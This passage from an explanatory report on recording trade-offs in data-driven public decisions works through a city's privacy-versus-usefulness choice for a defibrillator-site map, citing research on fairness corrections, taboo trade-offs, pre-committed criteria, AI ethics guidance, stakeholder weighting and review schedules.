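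A likely reason is that the correction affects only people near the cutoff. Suppose the county takes 60 people off its list of 500 who each have a 50% chance of returning to jail, and replaces them with 60 from the other group who each have a 47% chance. On average, 28.2 of those 60 places then go to people who would return to jail, down from 30, a loss of fewer than two correct choices in 500. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it. If it is right, the loss should be larger when a programme can help most of the people in need, or when the model predicts much worse for one group than for another.

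The result is good evidence against assuming a trade-off but weaker evidence that there is none, since one percentage point of 10,000 students is 100 places. The study mostly corrected for one characteristic at a time by one measure of fairness, so it doesn't contradict the proof that several measures can conflict. Outsiders can fully repeat only the DonorsChoose analysis, because the other data are confidential. Anyone who, like the kidney specialists, wants race left out of the formula would also reject separate cutoffs by race.

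The city's trade-off is partly real, since smaller squares on the map give the volunteers more information but make households easier to identify. However, the squares can vary in size. A 500-metre square may hold hundreds of flats in town and only two farms in the countryside, so a map with small squares in town and large ones elsewhere might be more informative than a uniform map and also protect households better. A team treats this step as a formality if it tries one alternative, finds a drawback and declares the conflict unavoidable.

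### Listing what is not for sale

Next, the city should write down its side constraints before anyone favours a particular map. One is never to publish calls to women's refuges, however useful they would be. Another is a limit on how many households the map may expose. Like the town's statistical office, the city should record that the first is a commitment and the second is a cutoff it may revise.

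People react strongly when someone weighs money against a thing they think should not be for sale. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could either pay for a boy's liver transplant or save the hospital a million dollars. Tetlock calls this a taboo trade-off because it sets a sacred value against money. Participants condemned the administrator for choosing the money. They also thought worse of him if he saved the boy after thinking for a long time than if he did so at once. When the choice was between two sick children, they thought better of him for taking a long time to decide.

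This reaction may increase the damages companies face in court. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, the economist Kip Viscusi (2000) gave about 500 people eligible for jury service written cases about a carmaker that had left a dangerous fault unrepaired. Participants wanted to punish the company more heavily if it had first compared the cost of the repair with the value of the lives at stake. They set larger damages when the company had put a higher value on each life, although this ought to count in its favour.

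The mock jurors had a point, since a company that has counted the deaths can't plead ignorance. But if a written analysis makes the penalty larger, a sensible company lawyer will advise against writing one. Both experiments used invented cases, and real juries hear lawyers' arguments and deliberate, so the effect's size in practice is uncertain. A regulator who wants honest records should still penalise a missing analysis at least as heavily as one that makes the company look bad.

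The same research suggests describing a choice by the harm people could suffer on each side. In the city's case, some people may die if the volunteers choose poor sites, and others may suffer if their neighbours learn how ill they are, so the choice isn't between privacy and convenience. That description is fair if it is true. A hospital that calls a saving "money for other patients" and then spends it on a new lobby is still making a taboo trade-off, under a more acceptable name.

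### Fixing criteria and weights before seeing results

A team that sees the results first can choose criteria that favor the option it already prefers. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reported six studies in which people choosing between applicants for jobs or college places inflated the importance of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had. Someone who wants to hire a man can decide that education matters most if he has the better degree, and that experience matters most if he doesn't. They can then discriminate while appearing unbiased, even to themselves.

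Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) found a similar pattern in *Constructed Criteria*. Participants choosing a police chief gave more importance to whichever strengths the male applicant had. In a further experiment, the discrimination disappeared among participants who committed to criteria before learning the applicants' gender. This is the best-known evidence for fixing criteria first.

The police chief study has not held up well. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann himself, repeated it with a much larger sample in *Creative destruction in science*. This time men slightly favoured the female applicant, by 0.13 standard deviations, and women showed almost no preference. The applicant's gender had no overall effect on the criteria. Of 194 scientists who forecast the result, 184 had expected men to discriminate against women.

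Attitudes may have changed in 15 years, or participants may have guessed the study's purpose and tried not to look sexist. People who had taken part in similar research were more likely to favour the woman. The new result partly fits the original idea, because participants who thought themselves especially objective did adjust the criteria, though in the woman's favour.

Tierney and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on committing to criteria first, but they report a large study by Charles Ebersole that tested commitment in a different task. Parents and people who planned to have children read about research comparing day care with care at home. Participants who had not committed to a method beforehand tended to reject the method of any study that contradicted their beliefs. Those who had first said which method they considered more reliable showed no such bias.

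That supports fixing criteria first, but nobody has shown convincingly that this commitment restrains people with a stake in the result. The usual worry about a company or research team is that it wants a certain answer. In Ebersole's data, there was no wishful thinking for the commitment to remove, because people's judgements followed what they already believed rather than what they hoped was true.

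Clear rules may also help keep stereotypes out of decisions. In a psychology dissertation, *Habits of meaning*, Girvan (2012) found that trained participants ignored stereotypes when the legal rules they applied were clear-cut. Criteria such as "useful" and "reasonably private" leave much more room for interpretation than a legal test with a definite answer, so a team should say how it will measure each one.

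The city settles on two measures. For the first, an analyst with the exact data will identify the 60 best sites, then count how many of them a volunteer could find from each published map. The second is the percentage of calls that are exposed, meaning that their square contains fewer than five homes. The city's panel can't agree on a single weight, but every member would give up at least five good sites, and none more than 15, to remove one percentage point of exposure. They also agree that no more than 3% of calls may be exposed in either the town or the countryside. They send all this to the city auditor before anyone draws a map.

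Fixing the criteria early takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even though the evidence for it is mixed. It achieves little if the team has already looked at the results in private, and it can't improve a bad measure. If Amsterdam had fixed its criteria a year earlier, it would have chosen the same doubtful definition of fairness. If the results reveal something the panel forgot, the panel should change the criteria openly and publish the outcome under both versions.

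### Comparing the options and writing down the rejected ones

The city's analysts draw four maps.

| Map | Good sites found, out of 60 | All calls exposed | Town calls exposed | Country calls exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 100-metre squares | 57 | 9% | 4% | 29% |
| B: 500-metre squares | 41 | 2% | 0.5% | 8% |
| C: one figure for each ward | 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| D: 250-metre squares in town, 1-kilometre squares elsewhere | 50 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

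On a graph of sites found against all calls exposed, A, C and D lie on the frontier. B doesn't, because D finds more sites and exposes fewer calls. The 3% limit then rules out A as well as B, which leaves C and D.

Choosing D over C gains 32 sites and adds one percentage point of exposure, so D is better at any weight below 32. The panel's highest weight was 15, so its members can choose D over C without settling their disagreement about the weight, and the record can show that the disagreement didn't affect that choice.

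The column for the countryside matters more than the graph. B looks quite safe overall, but it would expose country patients 16 times as often as town patients. A plot of two totals hides this kind of difference, so publishing an attractive graph can become a formality. The city should also say who drew up the list of options. If its analysts had prepared only A, B and C, the limit would have forced the panel to choose a map that misses 42 of the 60 sites.

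A short record can hold everything an outsider needs to dispute the decision:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Help volunteers choose 60 defibrillator sites |
| Not for sale | Calls to women's refuges; any detail about a patient |
| Limit | At most 3% of calls exposed in town or countryside (a cutoff, open to revision) |
| Weight | 5 to 15 sites for each percentage point of exposure; sent to the auditor on 2 February, before the maps existed |
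| Chosen | Map D |
| Rejected | A and B expose too many country calls; C misses 42 sites |
| Who loses | The 400 patients' calls still exposed; the countryside, where D finds 6 of the 12 best sites and B would have found 9 |
| Consulted | Volunteers, two patients' groups and three villages. The villages asked for smaller squares. The city refused, but its staff will use the exact data to advise them on sites |
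| Decided by | Director of public health, 9 March |
| Challenge | Write to the city auditor, who replies within 30 days |
| Review | 1 March next year, or at once if anyone identifies a household from the map |

A team will be most tempted to skip the entry on who loses. In this case, writing down the villages' loss led the city to offer them another kind of help.

### What official guidance requires

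Official guidance in Europe, Britain and the United States already covers much of this. It includes the European Commission expert group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the UK data protection regulator's *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, and the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for voluntary use.

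| Guidance | What the team should record | Who decides | When to stop or review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group | The conflict, the choice and the reasons | Someone who is accountable for the choice | Don't proceed if no trade-off is ethically acceptable; keep the decision under review |
| UK regulator | How it assessed the trade-offs and what it decided, in enough detail for an audit | Someone with clear responsibility, after an independent approval process | Review regularly, taking account of the views of people affected |
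| NIST | How much risk the organisation will tolerate and what risk remains | The organisation | Decide whether to proceed at all; monitor the system in use |

The British version is the most useful to an outsider, because someone independent has to approve the choice and the team should, where appropriate, explain it to the people affected. Only the European guidelines say explicitly that some conflicts have no acceptable resolution. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, which suits a framework for every industry but allows a careless company to set itself a lax standard and meet it. None of the three requires a team to decide how much weight to give each value before it sees the results.

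The EU's AI Act has since made part of this compulsory. The technical documentation for a high-risk system must cover any trade-offs the developer made in choosing technical solutions to meet the Act's requirements. This documentation is for regulators, so the public may never see it.

Written guidance may not change much by itself. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment in which 63 students and 105 professional developers responded to 11 short ethical problems. Participants told to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, answered no differently from the rest. The experiment tested one reading of one code on hypothetical problems, so it doesn't show that an enforced code is useless. It does suggest that putting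 a link to a code at the top of a form would have little effect.

Training could do more if it covers conflicts between ethical requirements. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes a course based on the EU's assessment list for AI projects. Participants learn to spot ethical problems, connect each one to a requirement, choose measures to deal with it and justify any trade-offs that remain. Checklists can encourage people to tick boxes, so the course includes group discussion to prevent this. Yet in the 90-minute exercise, groups discuss conflicts between requirements only "if time remains", so they probably often miss that discussion.

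Deng and colleagues find a similar mixture in companies. Toolkits, guidelines and documentation have become more common, but many practitioners still lack training, support from their organisations, and tools that fit their product. The review urges regulators to put real accountability ahead of compliance with procedures. For the city, that would mean checking whether the director could have chosen another map after reading the record, as well as whether every row has an entry.

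### Involving the people affected

Developers can't assume that other people share their priorities. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 743 people chosen to represent the US population, 755 online workers and 175 people who build AI. Participants picked the most important of 12 values, rated some of them in particular situations, and said which should take priority when two conflicted.

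The AI practitioners rated the values as less important on average than the other groups did. They also chose fairness more often than the general public, who put more emphasis on safety, privacy and performance. The sharpest disagreement was over fairness versus performance. People who had experienced discrimination did not put fairness higher than others did, but politically liberal people put it higher than conservatives did. A panel chosen only for its mix of backgrounds could therefore leave out a large part of public opinion.

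Priorities also vary with the decision. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) assigned 777 people in the United States to read about an automated system for health insurance, hiring, prison sentences or mortgages. Participants chose between levels of fairness, privacy, accuracy and protection from tampering, and their choices depended heavily on the situation. In three of the four situations, they preferred a human to make the decision. The city therefore can't use a survey about mortgages to decide how much weight to give a value.

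Such surveys cannot easily record a side constraint. For each trade-off, Bosri and colleagues offered a series of paired levels, from a system with strong favouritism and correct results to one with no favouritism and highly inaccurate results. They removed the neutral answer after a trial run. Someone who thinks favouritism is forbidden would pick the same answer as someone who dislikes it very much but would accept it for a large enough benefit. The survey also asked for written explanations, which a reader could use to tell the two apart.

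Some organisations could let the people affected set the weights directly. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried this in *WeBuildAI* with a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food and decides which organisation gets each donation. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as local poverty and distance. A computer modelled each person's priorities from these choices, though participants could write their own rules instead.

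For each new donation, every person's model ranks the possible recipients and gives them points by rank. Suppose there are three models, and the possible recipients are a shelter, a school and a church. The first model ranks them school, shelter, church; the second ranks them church, shelter, school; and the third ranks them shelter, school, church. With two points for first place and one for second, the shelter wins with four points, the school gets three and the church gets two.

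In tests on past donations, the system sent more food to poorer areas than the staff had, without longer journeys. Participants also thought the process was fairer. These results are encouraging, but they come from a small group of people at one charity who agreed that it should give away food. The method can't help people who object to the whole project, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did. Voting also counts an option that someone thinks should never be chosen the same as one they merely rank last.

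Involving people becomes a formality if it happens after the important choices. The city would learn most from the households that call ambulances often, which have more to lose than the volunteers and are much less likely to attend a meeting. It should ask them before it decides on the 3% limit.

### Naming who decides and allowing challenge

As the census committee showed, a known group can make and document a choice without including anyone who represents the people in the data. Recording who made the choice is still useful, because objectors then know whom to ask and the director of public health is less likely to claim later that "the model" chose the map. The analysts who draw up the options should not also choose between them, and complaints should go to someone who did neither.

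Developers don't often think about complaints. For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, about eight ethical principles. Privacy came up in 17 interviews, and one participant called the conflict between privacy and usefulness "the real challenge that we are always dealing with". The right to contest a system's decisions came up in only eight interviews. Many of these researchers may not have built systems that make decisions about people, so the figure could be higher in a bank or a welfare office.

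A good record lets people challenge a decision more precisely. A resident can say that the city miscounted the homes in a square, broke its own limit or ignored a fifth map. A resident who thinks the weight is wrong can see what weight would change the result. The city would prefer C to D only if it thought protecting 400 calls was worth more than 32 good defibrillator sites. Some people may think so, particularly if one of the calls was theirs. The auditor should answer them with reasons and have the power to do more than thank them for their comments.

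### Setting a date or a result that forces review

A balance that is right when it is chosen may be wrong a year later. In the Kansas programme, the correction kept working well for Black residents, but its results for Hispanic residents, who made up only about 11% of the people in the data, varied much more from one period to the next. An annual average for everyone would have hidden this. The city should likewise recount the exposed calls separately for town and countryside each time it updates the map.

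A fixed review date is easy to enforce, and it catches slow changes that nobody reports, such as a new commercial database that makes re-identification easier. An immediate review after a specified result, such as the first time someone identifies a household, deals with sudden changes. The city needs both, because the people an attacker identifies may never find out.

Review dates fail when missing them has no consequence. The US health privacy list is still much as officials wrote it in 2000, although McGraw suggested a review every two years. A default would give the date some force. For example, if the city hadn't finished its review by 1 March, it would add no new calls to the map until it had. The city can't take back calls it has already published, so it has good reason to start with larger squares than the panel thinks necessary and make them smaller later.
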